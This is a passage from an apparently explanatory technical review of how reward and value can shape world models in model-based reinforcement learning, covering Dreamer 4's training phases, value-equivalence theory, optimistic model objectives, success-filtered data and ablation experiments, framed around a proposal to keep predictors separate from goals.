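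Dreamer 4 can also learn from video without recorded actions. With actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it achieved 85% of the improvement that a full set of actions gave on one measure of image accuracy, and 100% on another. The developers see this as a way to use the huge supply of ordinary web video. Training on such video has a drawback for the safety proposal. When the actions are missing, the model has to predict what the player will choose as well as the effects of those choices, which makes modeling the player's aims more useful.

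### Attaching the task

In phase two, the developers turn the video model into an agent. They use the game's event data to label recordings with 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting an iron pickaxe. The transformer processes lists of numbers, called tokens, that represent the parts of the image and the actions at each moment. The developers add *agent tokens*, which receive the current task. Two small networks, called heads, use the agent tokens' final state to predict the player's actions and the rewards, now and over the next eight steps.

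Dreamer 4 learns to predict the player's actions, which gives it a policy that imitates people. This method is called *behaviour cloning*. During a test game, the developers can change the agent's goal by changing the task. They use a fixed list of tasks that begins with collecting logs and ends with mining diamonds.

A transformer's tokens exchange information through *attention*, in which each token draws on the contents of others. In Dreamer 4, the agent tokens receive information from the image, action and other tokens but send none back.

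Hafner and colleagues call this rule crucial for avoiding "causal confusion", in which the model credits an outcome to something that merely accompanied it. The task labels are especially risky because they come from events in the recordings, so a label can reveal how a clip ends. A corridor model given the label "get the prize" might predict the prize even after a move to the left. An actor practising inside such a model would get its reward whatever it did, so it would have nothing to learn from.

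Under the one-way rule, the task can influence the next frame only through an action. For example, the agent tokens receive "get the prize", the policy head outputs "right", and the image tokens respond to "right". If two tasks lead to the same action in the same situation, the transformer makes the same forecast for both. Dreamer 4's design therefore closes the input route, so the model doesn't have to learn to ignore the task.

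### Gradients ignore the attention rule

The attention rule limits what information the transformer can use when it makes a forecast, but not which losses change its weights. Gradients flow back through the same connections that carry information forward, so when an agent token attends to an image token, the policy and reward losses can change how the transformer computes that image token.

A network with two weights is enough to show this. It multiplies an input of 1 by a weight $w$ to get a latent number, and outputs that number as its forecast of a pixel's brightness. It then multiplies the latent number by a second weight $v$ to forecast the reward. The reward forecast reads the latent number, and nothing reads the reward forecast, as in Dreamer 4's rule. Let the true brightness and the true reward both be 1, and let training begin at $w=1$ and $v=2$. The brightness forecast is then perfect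 and the reward forecast is 2. With a squared loss on the reward, the gradient for $w$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}(vw-1)^2=2v(vw-1)=4.$$

A training step of size 0.05 lowers $w$ to 0.8, which lowers the brightness forecast from 1 to 0.8. The reward has therefore changed the brightness forecast, even though that forecast was not given the reward. If the reward forecast used $\mathrm{sg}(w)$ instead, its gradient with respect to $w$ would be zero and the brightness forecast would stay at 1.

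In this example, continued training would repair the damage as long as the brightness loss stays active. That loss pushes $w$ back up while the reward loss lowers $v$, and both forecasts are perfect at $w=1$ and $v=1$. Letting the reward gradient reach the model makes its weights depend on reward as well as on the video, but it doesn't have to make the forecasts worse. The two objectives may conflict when the network can't satisfy both.

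Dreamer 4's published training procedure leaves this route open in phase two. The only stop-gradient in its equations, including those in the appendices, holds the target fixed in the video loss. Hafner and colleagues also say they keep applying the video loss during phase two to preserve the model's existing abilities, which would be unnecessary if the policy and reward losses couldn't change the transformer.

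Dreamer 4's losses may also influence the model more evenly than DreamerV3's do. Dreamer 4 divides each loss by a running estimate of its typical size, so a small reward loss doesn't stay small beside a large video loss. The gradients can still differ in size, but there is one less reason to expect the video loss to dominate.

Dreamer 4's heads are small, so most of the computation that turns a scene and a task into an action must happen in the transformer. In DreamerV3, the actor is a separate network that receives a finished latent state. Dreamer 4 uses a single transformer for frames, actions, rewards and values, and after phase two its weights hold much of an imitation policy as well as a world model. The attention rule keeps the results of the policy's computation out of the video forecasts, but it doesn't give the policy its own weights.

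A stop-gradient on what the agent tokens read might not be enough to isolate the predictor, because training the agent tokens would still change any weights they share with the image tokens. Developers would also have to give the agent tokens their own weights, or freeze the transformer before phase two and train only the parts they add to it.

### Half the data shows success

Phase two draws half its recordings evenly from the whole collection and half from those in which the player completed one of the 20 tasks. This gives the agent more examples of success, which are otherwise rare for difficult items.

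Hafner and colleagues apply the behaviour-cloning loss only to the successful half and the video loss only to the evenly sampled half. They restrict the video loss this way to avoid "optimistic generations", so optimistic dynamics were a practical concern for them.

Their solution doesn't apply the success filter to the video loss, but the behaviour-cloning loss still trains on the filtered recordings and changes the transformer's shared weights. This doesn't directly reward the model for forecasting success, as a video loss on those recordings would, but it does train the transformer to detect whatever predicts the actions of players who are about to succeed. Experiments are needed to find out whether that affects the video forecasts, because the loss formulas and the attention rule can't settle it.

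### Training the policy with the model frozen

In phase three, the policy improves beyond imitation. Dreamer 4 starts imagined games from moments in the recordings, and the frozen transformer generates one continuation from each. The reward head scores each continuation. A new value head learns to estimate later rewards, and the policy head is trained to make actions more likely when they turn out better than the value head estimated. A penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the imitation policy.

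During reinforcement learning, only the policy and value heads change. The transformer keeps the weights it had at the end of phase two, so reinforcement learning can't make imagined results look better by altering the forecasts. It can still find actions that exploit errors already in the model. The transformer also keeps any changes that the policy and reward losses made to it earlier, so freezing a model doesn't guarantee that reward never shaped it.

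Freezing the transformer sacrifices little performance. Hafner and colleagues report in a footnote that training the whole transformer during this phase brings small additional benefits but needs more computation. They would also have to keep applying the video, reward and imitation losses so that the model kept its earlier functions. This is encouraging for designs that separate prediction from goals, because the developers chose the separated version for ordinary engineering reasons. But both versions start with a transformer that has already learned from rewards and actions by the end of phase two, so the comparison doesn't show how well an agent would do with a transformer frozen at the end of phase one.

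### The routes compared

Developers' choices are harder to trace than gradients, because papers seldom list every design that a team tried and dropped. Hafner and colleagues did publish a sequence of design changes to Dreamer 4's video model, which they judged by speed and by how closely generated videos resembled real ones. Over the sequence, a standard measure of the difference between generated and real videos fell from 306 to 57. The comparison did not use agents' scores, although a policy that imitates people chose the actions in the test videos. The team judged complete agents by the items those agents obtained, so reward probably influenced the choices in phase two. In phase three, the developers weighed the benefits of training the transformer against the drawbacks before deciding to freeze it.

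In the table, "closed" means that a route adds no new influence during that phase. Earlier influences remain in the weights.

| Route | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4, phase one: video pretraining | Dreamer 4, phase two: agent finetuning | Dreamer 4, phase three: imagination training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Open: reward and replayed critic losses | Closed | Open: policy and reward losses | Closed: transformer frozen |
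| Data | Open: the actor gathers the experience | Closed to the agent; human players made the recordings | Closed for the video loss; open through the policy loss | Closed: transformer frozen |
| Input | Closed: no task input | Closed: no task input | Closed: one-way attention | Closed: one-way attention |
| Selection | Open | Closed in the published design comparison | Probably open | Open: choice of whether to freeze |

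## What can be proved about value-shaped models

A more accurate world model doesn't always lead to a better policy, which is the main reason engineers let value shape the model. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) compared accuracy with reward across 1,000 models of a pole balancing on a cart and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. More accurate models tended to earn more reward when accuracy was measured on recordings of expert play, but there was no clear trend when it was measured on data covering the full range of situations.

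They also deliberately damaged a pole-balancing model whose controller earned a reward of 176. They searched for changes to its last layer, which holds about 1% of the model's weights, that would lower the reward without making the forecasts less accurate. The reward fell to 98, while accuracy on test data slightly improved. The plans made with the original and altered models were similar except at one moment, when a small change in the forecast led to a different action.

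A prediction loss averages over every recorded step, but a plan can depend on only a few of them. Lambert and colleagues therefore tried giving more weight to steps close to an expert's trajectory. This helped when there was little data, but the method requires knowing the best trajectory in advance.

A perfect model would have no such mismatch, because a planner could use it to predict the true consequences of any plan. The problem arises when a model must make some errors and its designers care where it makes them. The incentive to let value shape the model may weaken as predictors improve, but it won't disappear while the world is more complicated than the network.

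### Matching values instead of outcomes

*Value-aware model learning* trains a model to forecast how much the next state is worth, without requiring it to forecast which state comes next. Wei and colleagues trace it to a 2017 proposal by Amir-massoud Farahmand and co-workers, who used the loss

$$\min_{\hat M}\ \mathbb E_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\ \max_{V}\Big|V(s')-\mathbb E_{\hat s'\sim\hat M(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V(\hat s')\big]\Big|^2 .$$

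Here $s'$ is the actual next state, $\hat s'$ is a state drawn from the model, and $V$ is a function that gives each state a value. Nobody knows the true values at the start of training, so the loss uses whichever candidate $V$ makes the model's error largest. A later version, IterVAML, uses the agent's current value estimates instead.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) turned the same idea into a definition. It uses the Bellman operator, which takes a guess $v$ about what each state is worth and returns an updated guess:

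$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi,\ s'\sim p}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

For example, if the guess for square 4 of the corridor is 10, the updated guess for square 3 under "always right" is 9. A model has its own operator $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi$, which uses the model's rewards and transitions in place of the real ones. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$, if

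$$\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v=\mathcal T_\pi v\qquad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and }v\in\mathcal V .$$

Suppose that a door leads equally often to room A and room B, and that both rooms are worth 5. A model that always predicts room A still gives the door the correct value of 5, ignoring the discount. Its value error is zero, so a value-aware loss does not penalise it. A prediction loss would be infinite, because the model gives room B a probability of zero and the door leads there half the time.

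How much a value-equivalent model can get wrong depends on the set of policies $\Pi$ and the set of functions $\mathcal V$. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) cites a proof that if $\Pi$ contains every policy and $\mathcal V$ every function, the only value-equivalent model is the true environment. For example, one function assigns 1 to room B and 0 to everything else, so its expected value after opening the door is the probability of room B. A model that gets the expected value of every such function right must get every probability right. With fewer policies and functions, more models are value-equivalent.

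*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) loosened the definition to require only that the model give each policy in the set its correct total value, $\tilde v_\pi=v_\pi$. Many models can then qualify even if the set contains every policy. Features of the environment that never affect value, like the corridor's wallpaper, can change in any way in a qualifying model. Grimm and colleagues also prove that if a model gives every policy its correct value, the best policy in the model is also the best in the real environment. They show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss pushes its model towards this kind of equivalence.

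### Attaching a new goal to an old model

Grimm and colleagues prove their guarantee for one reward function. Suppose engineers keep the model that always predicts room A, an error that caused no trouble under the old goal, and attach a new goal under which room A is still worth 5 but room B is worth 0. Opening the door is now worth 2.5, but the planner still computes 5. If the agent could instead take a corridor worth a certain 4, it would open the door even though the corridor is better.

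This is a serious problem for any plan to reuse a model trained on value. Engineers who want to attach any goal they like would need value equivalence for every function, which means an accurate model. All world models leave things out, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that they don't need to capture every aspect of the environment. But a value-trained model leaves out whatever was irrelevant to the old goal, and a new goal may depend on those things.

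However, the errors can go in either direction. If room A had become worthless instead of room B, the same model would have undervalued the door. The old goal determined what the model learned to distinguish, but it didn't bias the model's predictions toward outcomes that the goal rated highly.

Training on the new goal could correct the model, but a common shortcut makes this less reliable. Programs often can't calculate the expected value of a model's forecasts, so they compare the value of one sampled forecast with the value of one real outcome. With rooms A and B worth 5 and 0, the two values differ half the time, giving an average squared error of 12.5, whether the model always predicts A, always predicts B or correctly gives each a probability of 0.5. Minimizing this error therefore doesn't favor the correct model over the other two. If there is also a room C, worth 2.5, that the door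 never leads to, a model that always predicts C has a lower error of 6.25.

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, prove that, in general, the sampled loss adds the variance of the model's value forecasts to the error it is supposed to measure, so it favours models that vary too little. Their correction draws several forecasts, estimates that variance and subtracts it. By their analysis, the fault that *λ-models* found in MuZero's loss comes from models that sample random outcomes, so a deterministic model such as MuZero's avoids it.

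Even then, the model can be wrong about what will happen. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under certain continuity conditions, some deterministic model can forecast the correct expected value one step ahead in a random environment. In the example, such a model would give the door its correct value of 2.5 by predicting room C, which the agent will never enter.

### A loss that favours optimistic forecasts

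Value-aware losses treat value as a target to match, so a forecast that is too high costs as much as one that is equally too low. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, instead train the model to increase value. The model and policy share one objective, which favours imagined games that are realistic and have high returns. In its simplest form, the model is a probability distribution $q$ over whole games $\tau$, and training maximises

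$$\mathbb E_{\tau\sim q}\big[\log R(\tau)+\log p(\tau)-\log q(\tau)\big],$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the return and $p(\tau)$ is the game's real probability. The first term favours high returns, while the other two penalise departures from reality. Let $Z=\sum_{\tau}p(\tau)R(\tau)$, which is the true expected return. The objective then equals

$$\log Z-\mathrm{KL}\!\left[q\ \Big\Vert\ \frac{p\,R}{Z}\right].$$

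The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are the same. The best model is therefore

$$q^*(\tau)=\frac{p(\tau)R(\tau)}{Z}.$$

Each game's probability in the best model is proportional to its true probability times its return. Suppose an action has a good outcome with a return of 9 and a bad outcome with a return of 1:

| Outcome | True probability | Return | Probability × return | Probability in the best model |
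|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Bad | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The model forecasts the good outcome five times as often as it happens. It scores higher on the objective (0.59) than an accurate model does (0.22), so its optimism isn't a failure of training. More data and a larger network wouldn't help, because the objective is designed to produce the most optimistic forecasts.

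In this model, the action appears to have an expected return of 5, although the true figure is 1.8. Eysenbach and colleagues correct for this when they train the policy. They replace the original reward with one that includes a penalty for transitions that the model forecasts too often. In the example, both outcomes then score $\log 1.8$, the logarithm of the true expected return. A separate network, trained to tell real transitions from forecast ones, estimates the penalty.

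The result requires positive rewards, and the amount of optimism depends on where the scale starts. Adding 10 to both returns makes them 19 and 11, and the probability of the good outcome in the best model falls from 0.5 to 0.16, although the extra points don't change which outcome is better. The proof covers a version of the objective in which the discount is learned, while the algorithm uses a simpler version. If each action has only one possible outcome, the best model is accurate, because it can't make a good outcome more likely without forecasting something impossible.

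Wei and colleagues describe two other methods that lead to similar forecasts. In the first, called VMBPO, the best model multiplies each true probability by the exponential of the value. With the returns in the table and no rescaling, it would give the good outcome a probability of 99.7%. The second uses the model to estimate a policy's real return from simulated games. Its estimates vary least if the model samples games in proportion to probability times return, so the same formula appears even though the method isn't meant to make the agent optimistic.

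### Tests of the optimistic model

Eysenbach and colleagues looked for this effect in a grid of 100 squares, where random noise sometimes pushed the agent to a neighbouring square. The real noise was equally likely to push in any direction, but in the trained model it tended to push the agent towards the goal. An agent trained with this model solved the real task faster than one that learned from a perfect model. They attribute the faster learning to the model's optimism, which makes rewards easier to find during training.

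A second grid experiment tested the penalty. The model had to make the same forecast for all nine squares in a block, so it couldn't represent obstacles properly. With the penalty, the agent avoided areas where the model was unreliable and reached the goal, but without it the agent tried to walk through a wall.

The distortions were easier to see in simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm has to push a puck, and the model predicted that the puck would move towards the arm before the arm touched it. In another, the model overestimated how likely a running robot was to stay upright after tripping. The physics of both simulators is deterministic, so the theory predicts no optimism for an ideal model. Eysenbach and colleagues explain that a network with limited capacity can't represent the physics exactly, so it models some outcomes as random. Any real network has limited capacity, so the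 exception for deterministic worlds is much less reassuring.

In the robot tasks, the policy's reward also omitted the penalty, because it discouraged exploration and hurt performance. The model still trained to favour valuable outcomes, but the policy lost the correction that the theory's bound depends on. In one drawer-opening task, the agent's value estimates were still more accurate and stable than those of a standard method whose model trains only on prediction. Optimism in the model therefore needn't make value estimates worse, since a policy can also exploit accidental errors in an ordinary model.

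Reusing the model for new goals worked better than the formula might suggest. In the 100-square grid, the optimistic model sped up learning on difficult tasks similar to the original and didn't slow it on dissimilar ones. But the model's errors would matter more to a planner that has to choose correctly without further practice in the real environment. Suppose a new goal makes the bad outcome in the table worth 10 and the good outcome worth 0. The action is actually worth 9, but a planner using the old model would value it at 5. Unlike the model that always predicts room A, this one still overpredicts outcomes that were valuable under its old goal.

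### Success-filtered data has the same effect

An ordinary prediction loss can produce the same forecasts if someone first filters the data for success. Suppose players take the action 1,000 times. The good outcome follows 100 times and the bad outcome 900 times. Players succeed in 90% of games after the good outcome and 10% after the bad one, so each group has 90 successes. If the training set contains only successful games, the good outcome follows the action in half of them. A model that fits this data perfectly gives the good outcome a probability of 0.5.

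The general formula is Bayes' rule:

$$p(s'\mid s,a,\text{success})=\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)\;P(\text{success}\mid s,a,s')}{P(\text{success}\mid s,a)}.$$

The two formulas match because Eysenbach and colleagues begin their derivation by treating a game's return as the probability that it solves the task. In this sense, training the model to increase return and training it to predict only successful games both teach it what usually happens when the task is solved.

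Leaving reward out of the loss formula doesn't guarantee an accurate model, because reward can still influence which recordings are used for training. More training makes the problem worse, because the model's predictions get closer to the frequencies in the filtered data. To avoid this, Dreamer 4 did not apply its video loss to the success-filtered half of its recordings.

A skilled policy's choices leave gaps in the data, but unlike selecting recordings by later success, they don't distort how often each outcome follows a given action. This depends on the model's inputs including everything that influenced the policy's choices. If a driver brakes because of ice that the camera doesn't capture, the recordings will make braking look more dangerous than it is.

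If the developers know the success rates, they can undo the effect by weighting each recording by one divided by the chance of success. In the example, the 90 successes after the good outcome then count as 100 games and the 90 after the bad outcome as 900, which restores the good outcome's true probability of 0.1. But they can't work out those rates from the successful games alone. Mixing in unfiltered recordings would reduce the bias without removing it.

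### Bias or steering

An optimistic forecast can do harm whether or not the model has a goal. If a planner must choose between the risky action in the table and a safe one worth 3, an accurate model leads it to the safe one. The optimistic model makes the risky action look worth 5, so the planner takes it and earns 1.8 on average.

A model can make distorted forecasts without steering. Training on filtered data doesn't push the model to choose forecasts for their effects, because its loss depends only on whether it matched the recordings. Its optimism is a bias that unfiltered data would correct.

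The joint objective in *Mismatched No More* is a harder case. At each step, training pushes the model towards next states that have high estimated value and that a classifier rates as real. This training has the same form as a policy's, with the forecast state in place of the action. Since value includes later rewards, a forecast also gets credit for what it leads to later in the imagined game. A model could meet this objective by computing which forecast would lead to the highest return, in which case it would be steering the imagined game. It could also meet the objective by storing inflated probabilities for good outcomes, without comparing futures. The published tests show that the forecasts are distorted, but they can't distinguish between these two explanations.

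A better test would change what the forecast causes, for instance by changing how the policy responds to it, while keeping the odds and values of the outcomes the same. A model with fixed inflated probabilities would still give the good outcome a probability of 0.5, while a steering model would change its forecast to suit the new response. Eysenbach and colleagues had no reason to run such a test, because they wanted a useful training signal. "Bias" is the better description on the evidence they report, but their objective pushes a model to steer much more strongly than filtered data does.

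### Agents contain world models

The theorem in *General agents need world models* is not evidence that world models and agents always occur together. Another version of the paper, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), states the theorem's assumptions in full. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state and always acts the same way given the same history and goal.

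The goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as "reach square 4, then square 2", or a choice between several sequences. The length of the longest sequence is the goal's depth. The agent counts as sufficiently general if, for every goal $\psi$ of depth up to $n$, its chance of success is close to the best possible:

$$P(\pi\text{ achieves }\psi)\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}P(\pi'\text{ achieves }\psi).$$

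From the agent's choices alone, Richens and colleagues can then estimate the probability $P$ of any transition, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

The method offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose pressing a button turns on a lamp with a probability of 0.3, and the agent will press it ten times. It first goes left to bet that the lamp will come on at most $k$ times, or right to bet that it will come on more than $k$ times. If $k$ is 2, going right wins 62% of the time, so an optimal agent goes right. If $k$ is 3, going left wins 65% of the time, so it goes left. The switch between 2 and 3 shows that the probability is about 0.3. Repeating this for every transition gives a full model of the environment.

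For a transition with a probability of 0.5, a model extracted from an optimal agent that can handle goals of depth 51 has an error of at most 0.1. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the limit rises to 0.14. Rare events are much harder to recover. For a probability of 0.001, the limit for the same optimal agent is 0.006, six times the probability itself, so the extracted model could miss a rare disaster completely.

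Agents whose goals concern only the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can pursue such goals optimally even if its choices contain no information about the transition probabilities. They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed some goals completely, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still fairly accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered deeper goals.

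*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state. This result assumes the agent achieves more than half the best possible success rate. A further result for deterministic agents needs only a far smaller set of goals, those that offer a choice between two sequences.

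The extension also shows that "contains" can mean very little. Cifuentes notes that an agent might receive the same observation in every state and still satisfy the theorem. After its first choice, such an agent can achieve the goals in the proof by moving at random, and it may achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Richens and colleagues caution that their theorem proves that a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

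### Why the reverse does not follow

A good world model needn't contain an agent. For example, a table of where each move leads in the corridor is a perfect world model, but it doesn't rank the squares, search for a route or choose a move.

Richens and colleagues describe three related problems. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a world model and a policy. Their own method recovers the world model from a policy and its goals. In each case, two of the three determine the third, at least approximately. A world model alone determines neither the goal nor the policy. The corridor table, for example, works equally well for an agent whose goal is the coin and one whose goal is the prize.

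The counterexample disproves only the claim that every world model contains an agent. A particular trained network might still contain one, especially if its training data includes agents. If a network could correctly predict what a general agent would do under every goal, someone could recover that agent's policy from the predictions. The network would then contain the policy in the same sense that Richens and colleagues' agents contain world models. It could still use the policy only to predict, like the network that forecast Mira's moves.

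## Experiments that cut or add training signals

Keeping reward out of a Dreamer world model's training usually lowers the agent's score, but removing observation prediction usually lowers it much more. The size of the first drop matters for safety, because developers are more likely to isolate predictors from reward if doing so lowers the score only a little.

### Removing reward or reconstruction

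Hafner and colleagues trained two altered versions of DreamerV3 on 14 varied tasks. One version blocked the gradients of reward and value prediction from reaching the model's representations, and the other blocked the gradients of screen reconstruction. The agent's performance depended mostly on reconstruction, so the team suggested that later agents might learn much of what they need from data without rewards. Dreamer 4 now starts its training this way.

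A later experiment in *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) gives an idea of how much reconstruction can matter. DreamerV3 has a published score of 14.5% on Crafter, a lightweight game modelled on Minecraft. The same design scored 3.2% when the reconstruction loss was removed and not replaced.

The 14-task experiment blocked only the reward gradients to the world model. Reward still trained the actor, and the actor still gathered the experience, so the world model trained without reward gradients learned from data that a reward-seeking agent had chosen.

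### Giving reward more weight

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2024) got a result in *HarmonyDream* that seems to point the other way. They worked mainly with DreamerV2, whose reward loss was about a hundredth the size of its reconstruction loss. On three simulated robot-arm tasks (pulling up a lever, pulling a handle sideways and hammering in a screw), they multiplied the reward loss by 1, 10 or 100. The agent needed considerably less experience to learn when the reward loss had more weight.

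The agents in that test gathered their own data, so better data could have caused part of the improvement. Ma and colleagues therefore also trained agents with different reward weights on the same fixed dataset of 250,000 steps. They then trained a small network to predict the positions of the task's objects from the latent states, and its errors were smaller when the world model had trained with a higher reward weight.

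In the lever task, the model trained at the default reward-loss weight had learned a false link between the movements of the arm and those of the lever. When the arm failed to lift the lever in one game, the model therefore forecast the wrong motion and the wrong rewards. With the reward loss multiplied by 100, the model kept track of whether the lever had moved. The larger reward weight made these forecasts more accurate, and there was no sign that it biased them towards success. But Ma and colleagues checked only objects that mattered to the task, so the model may have become worse at representing others.

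Their full method sets the weights automatically. It gives each loss $\mathcal L_i$ its own trainable number $\sigma_i$ and minimises

$$\sum_i\left[\frac{\mathcal L_i}{\sigma_i}+\log(1+\sigma_i)\right].$$

If the reconstruction loss is 100 and the reward loss is 1, the best values of $\sigma$ are about 101 and 1.6, so the two losses contribute 0.99 and 0.62 to the total. Reconstruction no longer dominates reward. The 1 inside the logarithm also makes the weight on a very small loss much smaller than it would otherwise be.

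Ma and colleagues ran each robot test five times. Their agent succeeded in over 90% of attempts at a difficult assembly task and over 75% at a pushing task, while ordinary DreamerV2 learned neither. Success rates on two tasks from another robot benchmark rose by 28 and 50 percentage points. With DreamerV3, the method reached 136.5% of the average human score across 26 Atari games after about two hours of play in each.

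The two findings are compatible. Hafner and colleagues cut reward's influence from its default level to zero, while Ma and colleagues raised it. The influence was already small at the default level, so removing it could do little harm even in a task where increasing it a hundredfold would help a lot.

How much the method helps also depends on the task. Ma and colleagues found it most useful when the important objects were small or the scenery was distracting. They saw only marginal gains on Crafter and the standard version of a popular set of robot tasks, where the important objects are easy to see. They also agree with Hafner and colleagues that reward alone isn't enough. When they removed the observation loss, DreamerV2 did worse and its results varied widely between runs.

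Evidence from systems related to MuZero is mostly consistent with this. EfficientZero's average score more than doubled when its designers added a loss for predicting the next encoded screen, but UniZero gained almost nothing from a decoder. Ma and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Anand and co-workers, in which MuZero made better use of its task signals when it also learned from observations.

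Ma and colleagues attribute the problems with reconstruction to complex environments and limited model capacity. If a network can't represent everything on the screen, reward helps determine what it keeps. A larger network would need that help less, so leaving reward out of the world model's training may reduce performance less as models grow. Nobody has yet tested this by repeating the same reward ablation across a wide range of model sizes.

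### World models without reconstruction

*MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) replaces DreamerV3's reconstruction loss with two others. One trains the world model to predict value, and the other trains it to predict which action led from one screen to the next. This makes Dreamer more like MuZero and gives reward-based gradients more influence over the representation.

MuDreamer had a mean score of 784.7 on 20 simulated control tasks with images as input, against 739.6 for DreamerV3, in three runs with different random seeds. The difference was far larger when videos of driving cars replaced the plain backgrounds, with MuDreamer averaging 517.0 and DreamerV3 83.6. In a task where a cup must catch a ball, the scores were 904.5 and 27.9.

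Burchi and Timofte trained decoders to turn the latent states back into pictures, to see what the states contained. For MuDreamer, they used a stop-gradient so that training the decoder couldn't affect the model. MuDreamer's pictures showed the robot's body against a blurred or single-coloured background, while DreamerV3's showed details of the background and often lost the body.

Neither model would suit a designer who wanted to choose a goal later. MuDreamer's states would be little help to an agent whose new goal concerned the cars, and DreamerV3's states failed to represent the robot that the agent was supposed to control. A loss that treats every pixel alike doesn't guarantee a generally useful model, at least in networks this small (about 15 to 18 million weights).

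MuDreamer did poorly on Crafter, where it scored 7.3% in tests by Hauri and Zenke. They suspect that actions are too weak a training signal in that game. Their own agent, Dreamer-CDP, returns to prediction, but it predicts an encoding of the next screen instead of its pixels. An encoder turns each screen $x_t$ into a list of numbers $u_t$. A predictor then estimates $u_{t+1}$ from the model's memory, and training minimises

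$$\mathcal L_{\text{CDP}}=-\sum_t\cos\!\big(\mathrm{sg}(u_{t+1}),\hat u_{t+1}\big).$$

Dreamer-CDP's loss has much the same form as EfficientZero's consistency loss. On the Crafter benchmark, Dreamer-CDP scored 16.2% on average over seven runs, and the difference from DreamerV3's 14.5% could easily be chance. The Crafter score gives extra credit for rare achievements, such as making an advanced tool. Dreamer-CDP earned less total reward than DreamerV3, 9.8 against 11.7.

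Both teams then removed parts of their designs:

| Agent | Signal removed | Full score | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuDreamer, 20 control tasks | Value prediction | 784.7 | 628.8 |
| MuDreamer, 20 control tasks | Action prediction | 784.7 | 648.0 |
| MuDreamer, 20 control tasks | Both | 784.7 | 505.4 |
| Dreamer-CDP, Crafter | Reward gradients | 16.2% | 12.7% |
| Dreamer-CDP, Crafter | Prediction of the encoded screen | 16.2% | 3.2% |
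| Dreamer-CDP, Crafter | Dynamics and representation losses | 16.2% | 6.3% |

The fourth row is the most relevant to safety. Hauri and Zenke describe this cut in their text as blocking gradients from the reward predictor, but in a caption as blocking both reward and value gradients. Either way, the agent lost about a fifth of its score and stayed fairly close to ordinary DreamerV3. Removing value prediction from MuDreamer also lowered its score by about a fifth, but MuDreamer still learned from rewards and, unlike DreamerV3, did not learn by predicting observations.

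### Exploring without a task

In all these experiments, the task reward still influenced which data was collected, either during the experiment or when the data was recorded earlier. Keller and colleagues also removed that influence by blocking the task reward's gradients and letting one of 24 intrinsic rewards guide exploration.

Nine of these rewards are based on curiosity and lead the agent to places where its predictions are wrong, uncertain or improving. Four others reward visits to states that the agent has rarely seen. The remaining eleven reward competency, the ability to bring about clearly different outcomes, for example by learning skills that an observer could tell apart. Keller and colleagues combined the rewards with DreamerV3, a world model that reconstructs the screen, and with two variants that work with encodings of the screen.

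They then trained a new actor for the real task inside each model and called its score *zero-shot*, because the agent had not yet collected any experience while trying to do that task.

#### Simulated bodies and Craftax

The simplest tests used 25 tasks in which a simulated body must balance, reach, walk or run. The agents received readings of the body's position and movement instead of images, and pretraining lasted a million steps. Many of the exploration methods matched agents trained on each task with its reward from the start. The summary score averages only the middle half of the results, so a method could match those agents overall and still fail on a few tasks.

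Craftax, a fast reimplementation of Crafter, was much harder. The best result, 51% of the supervised agent's score, took five million steps of pretraining from images. Many methods that had beaten random actions on the simulated bodies no longer did so on Craftax. More elaborate rewards weren't always better, and a simple curiosity reward based on prediction error did especially well.

Keller and colleagues point to the structure of Craftax as a reason for the gap. A player has to gather materials and make simple tools before making better ones, and has to remember things over long periods. Images alone probably don't explain the gap, because they also tested a simulated walker from images and curiosity worked well.

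The missing 49% can't be attributed to blocking reward gradients alone. The supervised agent also directed its exploration at the task, which gave its model more experience of relevant situations. The reward predictor may have been less accurate too, since it can't learn to recognise the reward for a stone pickaxe if the explorer never makes one.

Dreamer-CDP suggests that the missing experience matters more than the missing reward gradients. In nearly the same game, blocking reward gradients lowered that agent's score by about a fifth while the task's reward still guided its exploration. The two studies used different models and scoring methods, so the comparison is rough. A cleaner test would record everything the supervised Craftax agent did and train a second world model on that recording, with reward gradients blocked.

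#### Changing the task

A predictor that engineers plan to combine with a goal of their choice should work for more than one goal. Keller and colleagues tested this with a walker that explored in an environment designed for standing. They then trained separate actors to stand, walk and run inside the same model. With body readings as input, the best models matched or nearly matched those of task-supervised agents. With images as input, curiosity also transferred well, but the competency rewards did much worse.

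They also had a simulated robot arm explore a kitchen. One curiosity method produced a model good enough for the new actor to open the microwave every time. No method's model was good enough for the actor to open the hinged cabinet, and only one led to any success with the bottom burner, in 20% of attempts. All of these models learned without task reward, but they were only partly general because what they learned about still depended on exploration.

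#### Letting reward back in

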